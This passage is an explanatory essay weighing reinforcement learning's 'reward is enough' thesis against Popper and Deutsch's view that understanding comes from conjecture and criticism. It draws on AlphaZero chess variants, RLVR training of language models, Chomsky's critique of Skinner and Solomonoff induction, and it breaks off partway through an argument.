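# Can learning from reward produce understanding? Reinforcement learning and creative conjecture as accounts of general intelligence

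## The two accounts and what they disagree about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs which learn by trial and error. After acting, the program receives a number, called the reward, and over time it learns which actions bring the most reward. Some of the field's leading researchers think that such a program, in a rich enough world, could acquire general intelligence, the broad ability people have to cope with new problems. The best known are Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award, and David Silver, the lead researcher behind the Go program AlphaGo. Silver is a former student of Sutton's, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*. A rival account comes from the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing. They hold that understanding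 comes only from guessing explanations and looking for faults in them, and that nobody can fix the objective of that search in advance.

Chess illustrates the difference. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied how chess would play under nine small rule changes. One banned castling, in which the king and a rook move together to make the king safer. Another made stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, a win instead of a draw. For each variant, they trained AlphaZero from scratch. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself, without any human games. Its only feedback was the result of each game, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and this was enough for it to learn to play every variant well.

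People, not AlphaZero, chose the variants, because they were unhappy with the number of draws and the amount of memorised opening play in professional chess. They had competing guesses about what would follow. Without castling, exposed kings might lead to wild attacking games, or they might make players too afraid to attack. People can also ask questions that have no score to learn from, such as why stalemate is a draw when it was a win in Shatranj, a medieval ancestor of chess.

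Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) uses chess to make the same contrast. He writes that a machine with general intelligence could learn to win, but could also decline to win, play for the most interesting continuation, or invent a new game. A chess engine can do none of these other things, because its designers made it good at chess by ruling out such ideas. Sutton, by contrast, suggested in a conversation with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), that people may simply be very complicated reward maximisers in a very complicated world. The person who wonders about stalemate would then be doing what AlphaZero does, with a subtler reward.

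### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action, receives a reward, and enters a new situation. Its policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, for choosing the next action. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

"More" has to mean more over the long run, so the agent needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual one is a discounted sum:

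$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $R_1$ is the next reward, $R_2$ the one after it, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a cleaning robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ can either go to find its charger or pick up the litter beside it. If it goes, its reward is −1 on the first step, 0 on the second, and 4 on the third, when it reaches the charger. The trip is worth −1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 4) = 2.24. If it picks up the litter, it gets 1 at once and nothing on the next two steps, a total of 1, so it should go to find the charger. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the trip is worth −1 + 0 + (0.25 × 4) = 0, so it should pick up the litter.

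In chess, every reward before the end of the game is zero, so rewards give the agent little help in judging its position at move twelve. Most reinforcement learning methods therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come from a given position. Sutton described it in the AIhub conversation as an intuitive sense of how well one is doing. AlphaZero's neural network produces both an initial policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. A search then refines both by playing out continuations, with 800 simulations per move during training. To search ahead, an agent needs to know what each action would lead to. AlphaZero uses the rules of chess for this, but an agent in the physical world has to learn a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the consequences of its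 actions.

The reward carries very little information. AlphaZero receives the same −1 for a loss whether it went wrong on move 5 or move 50, and that number does not show what the mistake was. The agent must also try moves whose value it does not know, because nobody shows it the right one.

In supervised learning, by contrast, the learner gets examples with the right answers attached, and learns to reproduce those answers and extend them to new cases. A supervised chess program might study the games of masters and learn to predict the master's next move. This training gives the program no credit for finding a better move.

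### How current language models combine the two

A language model goes through both kinds of learning. The first phase, pre-training, is supervised. The model processes an enormous amount of text, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) came next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) defines this objective as the sum, over a text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next token. The resulting model continues text much as its human authors would have. Developers then usually train it on example answers to make it follow instructions.

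The next step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. An automatic check supplies the reward. As *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it, each token the model produces is an action, and the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to give models their final training in reasoning.

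In the most common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so the successes score 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below (most versions then rescale these figures). Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out, every token in an attempt gets the same reward, so a useless digression in a correct solution gets as much reward as the decisive step.

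If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So this training can only begin to work where pre-training already enables the model to produce some right answers. That makes language models hard to use as evidence in this dispute, because when one solves a hard problem, it is not obvious how much of its success comes from the reward and how much from the human text.

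### Explanations, and two senses of "understanding"

In the conjecture account, an explanation is a statement of what is there, how it behaves and why. A prediction or rule of thumb is not an explanation, however accurate it is. Neither is a finding, such as the result that in games AlphaZero played against itself at one minute per move, White scored 50.8 per cent under the ordinary rules and 51.1 per cent when stalemate counted as a win.

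Suppose someone proposes that well-played chess tends to end in a draw because stalemate rescues the weaker side. This is a conjecture, a guess at the solution to a problem, and nobody could have derived it from the scores. Criticism is any attempt to find errors in it, by argument or experiment. If the conjecture were right, we would expect more thinking time to stop producing more draws once stalemate counted as a win. Tomašev and colleagues found that the share of draws rose with thinking time in every variant, including the one where stalemate is a win, and they took this as a hint that all the variants are drawn with best play. This does not quite refute the conjecture, since stalemate might still save many endings, but its defender now needs a better version.

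Much of the disagreement between the two accounts arises because "understanding" has at least two senses. Practical understanding is the ability to act well when circumstances change. Explanatory understanding is having an explanation that one can use, criticise and improve. A person can have either without the other. For example, a cook may be able to rescue any curdled sauce without knowing why sauces curdle, while a chemist who knows why may be unable to rescue one.

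Sutton uses the practical sense of "understanding". In the AIhub conversation, he said that to understand the world means "predicting and controlling our data stream", the flow of sensations that an agent receives as it acts. Deutsch uses the explanatory sense, and reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) claims that RLVR pushes a model toward "genuine procedural understanding". This is a claim about reliable performance, and Deutsch could accept it without changing his position.

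Even understanding in the practical sense requires more than high scores. The AlphaZero experiment shows how quickly reward can produce skill in a new game, but the researchers trained the program from scratch for each variant. They did not test how the program that had mastered ordinary chess coped without castling, which is the sort of test needed to show practical understanding.

Sutton has also agreed with Hanson that the explanations people give are mostly made-up stories. They were discussing psychology, and he meant the stories people tell about their own minds and behaviour. Someone who is wrong about why they chose a move can still correctly explain why the tides rise, so the remark does little to weaken Deutsch's claim that scientific explanations are real knowledge. It does raise a difficulty for anyone who wants to show that a system understands something by asking it to explain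 itself.

### Skinner, Chomsky and Popper

The idea of learning from reward is older than computers. In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in his "law of effect" that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. B. F. Skinner made this into an experimental science. He put a rat in a box with a bar that released a food pellet, and studied how the timing of the pellets affected how often the rat pressed the bar. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957) he extended this account to human speech.

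The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) replied in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* that the extension was an illusion. In the box, "reinforcement" has a clear meaning because the experimenter can point to the pellet. In Skinner's book, the word covers an artist's effect on other people, a writer's readers centuries later, and the pleasure of talking to oneself. In this usage, a reinforcing event need not reach the person, or even happen. Chomsky argued that when the word is used this broadly, "X is reinforced by Y" means little more than that X wants or likes Y, and the claim that all speech depends on reinforcement is empty.

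He went on to argue that the claim is false if one takes the word strictly. Rats that had explored a maze without food made markedly fewer errors once food appeared than rats that had not explored it. Monkeys kept up their performance on discrimination tasks when the only reward was a thirty-second look out of a window. An immigrant's small child picks up the new language from other children in the street, without an adult carefully rewarding each correct phrase.

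The charge of emptiness fails against AlphaZero, a modern reinforcement learning system, because its designers specified its reward before training began. Sutton and his colleagues also do not share Skinner's belief that the learner's own contribution is trivial. Sutton says that his field is all about what goes on inside the mind, and that an agent needs a model of its world. That view is consistent with a rat mapping a maze before there is any food in it.

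The charge has more force when the reward account is applied to people. Sutton told Hanson that we do not know what our rewards are, and that they probably include valuing an understanding of the world for its own sake. Chomsky had complained of a very similar move, in which theorists added drives for curiosity and exploration to explain the monkeys that did not fit their theory. The idea is not empty for machines, because an engineer can define a curiosity reward in advance and see what it produces. But nobody has yet specified the human reward, so it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the claim that we maximise it. Sutton calls the idea of a single-number reward his null hypothesis, and he means to hold it for as long as he can.

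The conjecture account comes from Popper, who rejected induction, the supposed derivation of general theories from repeated observations, and held that theories are bold guesses that observation can only test. Chomsky was not a follower of Popper, but he reached a similar view at the end of the review, where he described the child as a "hypothesis-forming" system. Chomsky and Deutsch disagree about what such a system starts with. Chomsky asked what built-in structure would let it arrive at a grammar, while Deutsch insists that a general intelligence must be able to reach any idea.

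### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether reward can produce understanding may mean one of three things: whether it could do so in principle, given enough time and a suitable world; whether the systems companies train today have any explanatory understanding; or whether reward is the best route to a machine that has it. Evidence on one of these often has little bearing on the others. If today's language models turned out to explain nothing, that would be a fact about today's training and would not settle what reward could produce in principle. A proof that a perfect reward maximiser must have some ability would not show how hard it is to build one.

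Sutton's answers differ from question to question. He says yes in principle, but in the AIhub conversation he claims only that reward is enough to specify the problem of intelligence, not to solve it. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides on the 2021 paper in which he, Silver and two colleagues made the case, leaves efficient maximisation of reward as a challenge for researchers. He is a severe critic of present systems. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models mimic people who have a model of the world but do not have one themselves. Patel objected that a model which had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving mathematical problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to computation and planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from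 experience. He has no doubt that learning from experience is the best route, and The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* quotes him calling for agents that learn continually and for world models and planning.

Deutsch agrees with him that current progress is not what it seems, but for quite different reasons. According to the summary of his talk in Deutsch and Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, progress in AI is not progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. He is just as definite about the best route, saying that the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped".

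Deutsch's answer to the question of principle is less clear. He has no doubt that a computer could think. He also writes that the evolution of our ancestors is the only known case of thought beginning, and evolution worked by variation and selection, without explanations. When he considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world, he objects that success would involve vast suffering, but he does not say that the attempt must fail. He does rule out a thinking program whose decisions are dominated by a stream of external rewards, which he compares to poison. So he may object to reward more as an account of how a mind works than as an account of how one could come into existence.

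## The argument that understanding requires conjecture and criticism

Deutsch's objection to reward comes from a theory of knowledge that Popper developed in the 1930s, before there were electronic computers. Deutsch came across it more or less by accident at Cambridge. He told Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, a podcast interview, that he had written an essay on the importance of doing induction properly and sent it to his college tutor, a historian, to give them something to talk about. The tutor asked whether "that Popper chappy" had not proved induction wrong, so Deutsch bought a Popper book. He thinks it took about four years and several more of Popper's books to get from the point where he would have called himself a Popperian to actually understanding the idea.

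### Popper on where theories come from

The usual example of induction is inferring that the sun will always rise because it has risen every day so far. This inference is not logically valid, and many philosophers have tried to repair it by saying that the observations make the theory probable rather than certain. Popper rejected this repair and held that nobody ever justifies a theory, even partly. He held that people guess theories and then look for errors in them, and that it is rational to act on the theory that has best survived this criticism.

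One of Popper's reasons is that observing requires a question. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he describes telling a group of physics students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe.

He also pointed out that great theories often contradict the findings they supposedly came from. In the textbook story, Newton generalised from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler's third law states that $a^3/T^2$ is the same for every planet, where $a$ is the planet's average distance from the sun and $T$ is the time it takes to go round. In Newton's theory, with suitable units,

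$$\frac{a^3}{T^2} = m_0 + m_1$$

where $m_0$ is the mass of the sun and $m_1$ the mass of the planet. Since the planets have different masses, the ratio cannot be the same for all of them. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so for Jupiter the discrepancy is about 0.1 per cent. Nobody can validly derive a theory from premises that it contradicts, as Popper argued in *Objective Knowledge* (1972). Only after Newton had guessed his theory could anyone see that Kepler's laws were approximations, and why they were such good ones.

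Popper rejected what he called the bucket theory of the mind, in which the senses pour material in and knowledge is whatever collects at the bottom. He compared the mind instead to a searchlight, because what people observe depends on where they direct their attention, guided by their problems and expectations. Pre-training a language model looks much like filling a bucket, since the model doesn't select the text it receives. A reinforcement learning agent is harder to classify because its actions affect what it observes next.

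Popper summed up the growth of knowledge in a short schema:

$$P_1 \rightarrow TT \rightarrow EE \rightarrow P_2$$

A problem ($P_1$) leads someone to propose a tentative theory ($TT$). Error elimination ($EE$), by argument or experiment, removes some of the theory's mistakes and raises a new problem ($P_2$).

Deutsch gave Walker an example that fits the schema well, from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, which was written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. The problem is why there are so many more icebergs in the far south than in the far north. Verne's tentative theory is that icebergs break off glaciers and glaciers form only on land, so there must be a southern continent. To eliminate errors, one might ask whether frozen sea can also produce icebergs, or whether the south really does have more of them (Deutsch admitted that he had never looked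 it up). If the theory survives, it raises a new problem, such as how the continent came to have so much ice. Verne explained the icebergs by guessing that something existed that nobody had seen and that was nothing like an iceberg. An inductive argument, that explorers had found continents elsewhere and so would find one here, would not have explained the icebergs.

Popper (1968) also distinguished knowledge as a state of mind from objective knowledge, which consists of problems, theories and arguments. His example of objective knowledge that needs no knower was a book of logarithms that a computer calculated and printed. So a machine could add to human knowledge without understanding any of it, and a good explanation in a machine's output would not by itself show that the machine understood it.

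### Whether evidence can make a theory more probable

Bayesians argue, against Popper, that theories need not be derived from observations if observations can make them more probable. They represent how strongly a person believes a theory as a probability and revise it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Deutsch accepts the theorem but rejects the idea that science consists of raising our confidence in true theories. He relies on a proof that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s.

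A die shows how the proof works. Someone rolls a fair die out of sight. The theory $h$ is that it shows a six, and the evidence $e$ is that the number is even. The evidence raises the probability of $h$ from 1/6 to 1/3. But $h$ is equivalent to two statements taken together: "the number is even or a six", and "if the number is even, it is a six". The evidence implies the statement that the number is even or a six, so the probability of that statement rises from 1/2 to 1. The evidence does not imply that if the number is even, it is a six. That statement is true of 1, 3, 5 and 6, which gives it a probability of 2/3 at the start, and only 1/3 once we know that the number is even. In general,

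$$P(e \rightarrow h \mid e) - P(e \rightarrow h) = -\,(1 - P(h \mid e))(1 - P(e))$$

and the right-hand side is never positive. The evidence never supports the part of the theory that goes beyond it, or so Popper and Miller concluded. Deutsch told Walker that he and a colleague had been trying for several years to write this up in a form that people would take on board.

The algebra is undisputed, but Popper and Miller are wrong to treat "if even, then six" as the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mixture of red and white balls, and every mixture is equally likely beforehand. After nine reds in ten draws, the probability that the next ball is red rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, even though the draws do not logically imply anything about that ball. Popper and Miller could split this prediction in the same way and get the same result, but someone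 betting on the next ball should still use 0.83.

The reward account does not depend on how this question is resolved. Popper and Miller's theorem concerns how far evidence supports an existing theory. To argue against learning from reward, Deutsch needs a claim about where theories come from.

### Deutsch's argument, step by step

Deutsch's argument is spread over *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, and *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

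1. A general intelligence is a system that can create new explanations.
2. Observations do not imply explanations, so every new explanation starts as a guess.
3. Updating on experience can only fine-tune the guesses a system already has, or choose among them.
4. The search for explanations has no objective that anyone could fix beforehand, because no test picks out the true ones.
5. Objectives are themselves ideas, which a thinker invents, criticises and replaces as the search goes on.
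6. Training a program to meet a testable objective fixes the objective beforehand, and works by shutting out ideas that do not serve it.

Therefore, such training cannot create an AGI.

Deutsch intends "updating" to cover reward as well as Bayes' theorem. The LessWrong thread *Creative blocks*, named after the essay, discusses a passage in which he complains that Bayesianism allows only a behaviourist model of values, in which experience reinforces some values and extinguishes others. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes another passage, in which he finds it ironic that psychologists have largely given up behaviourism while computer scientists still hope to build human-type thinking along the same lines.

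Deutsch again uses chess to illustrate how training shuts ideas out. Every position has a finite tree of possible continuations, far too big to search completely. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to branches likely to end in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. AlphaZero fits this description well, since its policy steers the search towards a few promising moves. A person learning chess, by contrast, may borrow ideas from their other interests, or try to win with an amusing arrangement of the pieces, and they get better because they enjoy playing. An AGI would have to look for a better goal, under constraints that nobody knows yet, and Deutsch thinks that narrowing the search is exactly the wrong way to build one.

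This is convincing about chess engines, but few people think chess engines are general intelligences. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel objected that AlphaZero started as an almost blank network, and asked whether a similar network trained on financial history would also be working out the right trades for itself. Deutsch thought something like this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas. He thought a trading program might make some money, but the valuable thing would be its designer's idea of how to search for trades. In his view, no program short of an AGI could have come up with the idea that a smartphone would be good to have.

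Today's language models are a harder case for Deutsch than AlphaZero. They can suggest a new chess variant or discuss the merits of throwing a game, so it is hard to maintain that their training has removed the capacity to consider such things. Deutsch could say that they are reworking what people have written. That may be true, but it is an objection to where their ideas come from, and the premise was about the range of ideas they can have.

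### Whether updating can produce a new idea

Deutsch gives an example of a guess that updating could not supply. An early human watching somebody make fire sees that person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it, and has to guess what these actions are for.

Suppose the observer has thought of three answers: decorating the wood (probability 0.5), sharpening the tool (0.3), and testing how hard the wood is (0.2). Then the kindling goes into the groove, which is unlikely on all three answers, with probabilities of, say, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 respectively. Bayes' theorem multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results, so "testing the wood" rises from 0.2 to about 0.48, and the observer becomes more confident of a wrong answer. Making a fire gets no probability because it was not on the list. Adding "something I haven't thought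 of" to the list does not help much, since nobody can say how likely the kindling would be on a theory that nobody has thought of.

Bayesians have a good reply, which is to put everything on the list. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what will be observed next. Before any data arrive, a program that is $|p|$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, so that shorter programs count for more. The probability of observing a sequence $x$ is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

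$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $U$ is a computer that can run any program. Learning means crossing out each program whose output disagrees with the data. Solomonoff later proved that if some computable process generates the data, the predictions converge on the right ones. The expected sum of the squared errors, over a sequence of any length, is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. The observer by the fire would have had the right hypothesis from the start, among infinitely many others. One commenter in *Creative blocks* thought this was already what people on the forum meant by general intelligence, and that Deutsch's quarrel with them was largely imaginary.

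Deutsch's best answer is that a list of every possible theory doesn't help anyone find a good one. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's procedure exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. Approximations that try programs in order of length soon have too many to try. There are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and 300 bits can store only about 37 characters of text. Newton did not find his theory that way. A procedure that already includes every theory explains how to weigh Newton's theory against its rivals, but not how one person came to think of it within a few decades.

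A second answer, which I find weaker in its usual form, uses the example of the calendar. In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch recalls seeing thousands of dates that began with "19" and not being surprised when they started to begin with "20". A learner that only extrapolated the first two digits would have been wrong, but one that had also observed people counting would have expected the change, and Solomonoff's procedure uses all the data. The stronger version is that a program can print the right observations without containing an account of what exists or why, so the shortest successful predictor may not be an explanation in Deutsch's sense.

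The premise that updating only chooses among existing ideas is not true in principle. Deutsch grants that the quest for understanding is, in the broadest sense, a search through a space of ideas too large to search exhaustively. If every idea in that space counts as existing, then people also only choose among existing ideas. If an idea exists only once somebody has formulated it, then training already produces new ones, because nobody wrote AlphaZero's evaluations of chess positions into it beforehand. The remaining claim is that updating needs a method for supplying a manageable number of good guesses, which neither Bayes' theorem nor a reward provides.

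### What makes an explanation good

The next two premises depend on Deutsch's view that the search is for explanations that are hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would stop it from explaining what it is meant to explain.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch contrasts two explanations of the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades abducts Persephone, and a deal obliges her to return to him for part of every year. Her mother Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, is sad while she is away, and this brings winter. Almost every detail could be different. Another god could be sad for another reason, or angry, and the myth would account for winter just as well. If the ancient Greeks had learned that Australia has its summer during their winter, they could have added that Demeter's sadness drives warmth away from her to distant places. The modern explanation is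 that the earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Nobody can adjust this to give both hemispheres summer at the same time without giving up the geometry that explains the seasons.

Both stories are testable, which is why Deutsch thinks testability is not enough. Someone could go on forever replacing each failed myth with another equally arbitrary one without learning anything about the seasons.

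Walker asked Deutsch by what standard an explanation counts as hard to vary. Deutsch answered that the standard is ultimately the state of the argument. A good explanation is one whose rivals people have refuted, along with the assumptions behind them. He gave the example of somebody who says that the earth is flat and only looks round because light travels in curves. This would save the flat-earth theory but spoil many other explanations, and the theory has nothing to put in their place. Deutsch's answer is sensible, but it doesn't give a way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary. Two competent people could disagree about how much an adjustment spoils, and no calculation would settle it.

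*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) distinguishes how far a model can vary internally while making the same predictions from how much it has to change before it can predict data of a new kind. It proposes measuring the first by the size of the "Rashomon set", which contains all the models that fit the data about equally well, and the second by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

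Neither quite captures the idea. Physicists can write Newtonian mechanics in terms of forces or energy and get the same predictions, but this variation is hardly a fault in the explanation. Kolmogorov complexity, like Solomonoff's procedure, is not computable in general.

Critics usually count it against Deutsch that there is no measure of how hard an explanation is to vary, since this makes it difficult to check his claim that a given system has no good explanations. But his argument may depend on the lack of one. If somebody found a reliable measure, it would be a testable objective, and a company could train a program to maximise it.

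### Whether anyone can fix the objective beforehand

Deutsch's most direct argument on this point, in the full version of *Creative Blocks*, uses the example of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravitational effects. If you wanted a program to produce a new explanation of dark matter and specified the task by listing the acceptable answers, none of them would be new, because you would have had to create them yourself to write the list.

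A specification can also be a test instead of a list. A mathematician can say exactly what would count as a proof of a conjecture before anybody has one, and a program can check a proposed proof line by line. Recognising a solution is often much easier than finding it, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on this difference.

In reply, Deutsch can say that explanations of the physical world have no such checker. He agrees with Popper that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth, and he denies that predictive success can serve as a substitute. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. It could tell engineers that their spaceship would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why and how to prevent it.

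The claim about truth seems right to me as far as it goes, since no finite set of tests can prove a universal theory. But some fixed objectives may still be useful. Popper, for example, recommended preferring the theory that has best survived criticism. This rule is hard to automate because the standards of criticism change too. Deutsch told Patel that some misconceptions about quantum theory come from mistaken ideas about scientific method, so physicists may have to argue about what counts as a good argument before they can settle the physics.

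Judges who understand explanations could supply the missing check. Deutsch considers a version of this in which a program improves by taking the Turing test with many human judges over the internet, each of whom converses with it and tries to tell whether it is a person. He answers that this assumes a program is closer to being a person the longer it keeps the judge unsure, which he sees no reason to expect. He also imagines making disobedience a compulsory school subject, with daily lessons and a test at the end of term, where pupils could show disobedience by not attending.

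The joke about the school does show something odd about rewarding a system for independence from rewards. But the point about the judges shows only that a program that learned to fool people might have learned nothing else. Deutsch has not shown that no sequence of judgements could ever lead to a program that creates explanations.

### Creativity without a specification

Critics also complain that Deutsch makes creativity essential without saying what it is, and he partly agrees. In *Creative Blocks* he writes that no brain on earth is close to knowing what brains do to achieve their unique abilities, and that clearing away philosophical mistakes will not by itself provide the answer. He claims that without Popper's theory of knowledge, nobody can begin to guess what an AGI program has to do.

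Deutsch is nevertheless optimistic that the answer "cannot be all that difficult". He argues that humans have the ability and apes do not, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and the missing piece may be a single idea. This does not follow, because intelligence might need four components, three of which apes already have. The genetic difference would then encode only the fourth, which might be useless without the others. A reader in the *Creative blocks* thread objected separately that a mother's influence on the developing brain, or the culture a child grows up in, might supply part of what is missing.

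Without a specification, creativity is also hard to tell from very good programming. Patel described a cat that wants to get through a door. It climbs on to a counter and jumps at the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. To Patel this looked like a conjecture followed by an experiment. Deutsch replied that an animal's genes contain a vast amount of knowledge that lets it cope with unfamiliar surroundings, as when a wolf chases a rabbit through trees it has never seen. He said this does not require creativity, because another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances.

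Whether two individuals do the same thing in the same circumstances cannot be the test of understanding, because a thinking machine would fail it. Deutsch says in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that nothing is lost by assuming an AGI is deterministic, and two copies of a deterministic AGI would do the same thing. He needs to distinguish knowledge that was already in the genes (or the code) from knowledge that the individual created. That distinction is reasonable, but applying it to a particular cat or language model takes a good deal of evidence.

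### From a fixed reward to a fixed mind

Even if Deutsch is right that objectives are ideas and that a thinker must be able to criticise them, an agent with a fixed reward might still criticise many of its own objectives. A chess learner rewarded only for winning could come to aim at controlling the centre, find positions in which this loses games, and replace the aim with a better one. In a richer world, the chain of such subgoals could become very long, and most of what the agent did would serve aims it had formed and could revise.

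Deutsch's best reply is that such an agent can fault a subgoal only for failing to bring reward, and cannot conclude that the reward itself is a mistake. People seem able to reach that kind of conclusion about their own goals, as when Kramnik and his colleagues decided that something was wrong with well-played chess and looked for different rules. Sutton would say that they were serving some subtler reward. Deciding between these two accounts would require knowing whether people have an ultimate aim that they cannot criticize, and neither side has shown whether they do.

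A more serious gap is that Deutsch gives no separate argument that training a program with a fixed objective must produce a mind with fixed objectives. His complaints about a mind under the control of external rewards apply only to the latter. During reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that changes the program, and the program need not represent it or have it as a goal. A language model in ordinary use typically receives no reward at all. A program trained with a fixed objective may therefore not have fixed objectives of its own.

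The claim that updating only chooses among existing guesses, the lack of a measure for good explanations, and the mystery about creativity are reasons to doubt present methods, but a new discovery could remove any of them. Only the premises about objectives could rule out training in principle. They do so if the objective used in training must still control the finished mind. Evolution is evidence against this, because it selected only for reproduction but produced people who decide not to have children.

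## The argument that reward is enough, and what has been proved

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) hypothesise that the intelligence of an agent acting in its environment, along with its associated abilities, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent perceives, remembers and communicates because doing so helps it to get more reward. Silver and colleagues describe reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and suggest that it drove the emergence of natural intelligence.

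They also conjecture that an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise reward, in a rich enough environment, will develop general intelligence in practice. Someone could accept the hypothesis and reject the conjecture, for example by holding that squirrels evolved their abilities because these helped them to reproduce, but that no learning algorithm could find the same abilities in a reasonable time.

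Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. It concerns which goals a reward can express, whereas *Reward is enough* needs only some goals that an agent cannot achieve without intelligence. Much of the mathematics concerns the reward hypothesis, so it bears less directly on the 2021 paper than it may seem to. The McGill University slides suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title for the paper, which would put less emphasis on the reward being a number.

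### Why a squirrel needs a memory

A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, collect them, choose where to hide them, and remember where they are. It also does better if it can bluff other squirrels about the hiding places. The squirrel needs a good memory to avoid going hungry, even though nobody rewards it for memory itself.

Silver and colleagues' other main example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection. It has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them, and remember where they are. It would do better if it could follow a conversation well enough to predict future mess, or encourage young children to make less mess.

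Anyone can produce a particular behaviour by choosing a reward for it, such as a point for every grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues make the much stronger claim that abilities will appear without being rewarded directly, and that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. A simple agent would pick up the pebbles it came across. To collect many more, an agent might have to understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation.

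"Reward is enough" defines knowledge as information inside the agent, including the parameters of the functions it uses to choose actions or predict rewards. Some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn. But an early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and had to cope with polar bears or locusts, ice or mud. No agent has room for everything it might need in all these lives, so it has to learn what its own life requires. The definition suits an account of practical understanding, but it covers both the gazelle's reflex and Newton's theory without drawing the distinction between them that matters most to Deutsch.

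Silver and colleagues explain language in a similar way. An agent that understands a warning can avoid harm, and one that can negotiate may get more food. They doubt that predicting text is enough to produce these abilities, because people also use language to deal with events that no collection of text covers, such as a new disease. In their account, a single long life requires an agent to generalise. A fruit-eating animal may find a different tree every day, and may also face an injury or a drought, so it has to apply what it learned in past situations to new ones.

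"Reward is enough" has no section on creativity, but lists it with imagination and common sense among further abilities for the reader to consider. It argues that learning from a fixed set of data would not be enough for creativity, since records of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. This is a reason to let an agent act and explore, but it does not show how the agent would come to think of a harvester.

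### From needing an ability to acquiring it

Silver and colleagues say that an environment "demands" an ability if an agent needs it to get a lot of reward. Their argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. In a rich environment, no agent can get a lot of reward without perception, language, planning and so on.
2. So any agent that does get a lot of reward has these abilities.
3. A good reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its behaviour to get more reward.
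4. So it will eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands.

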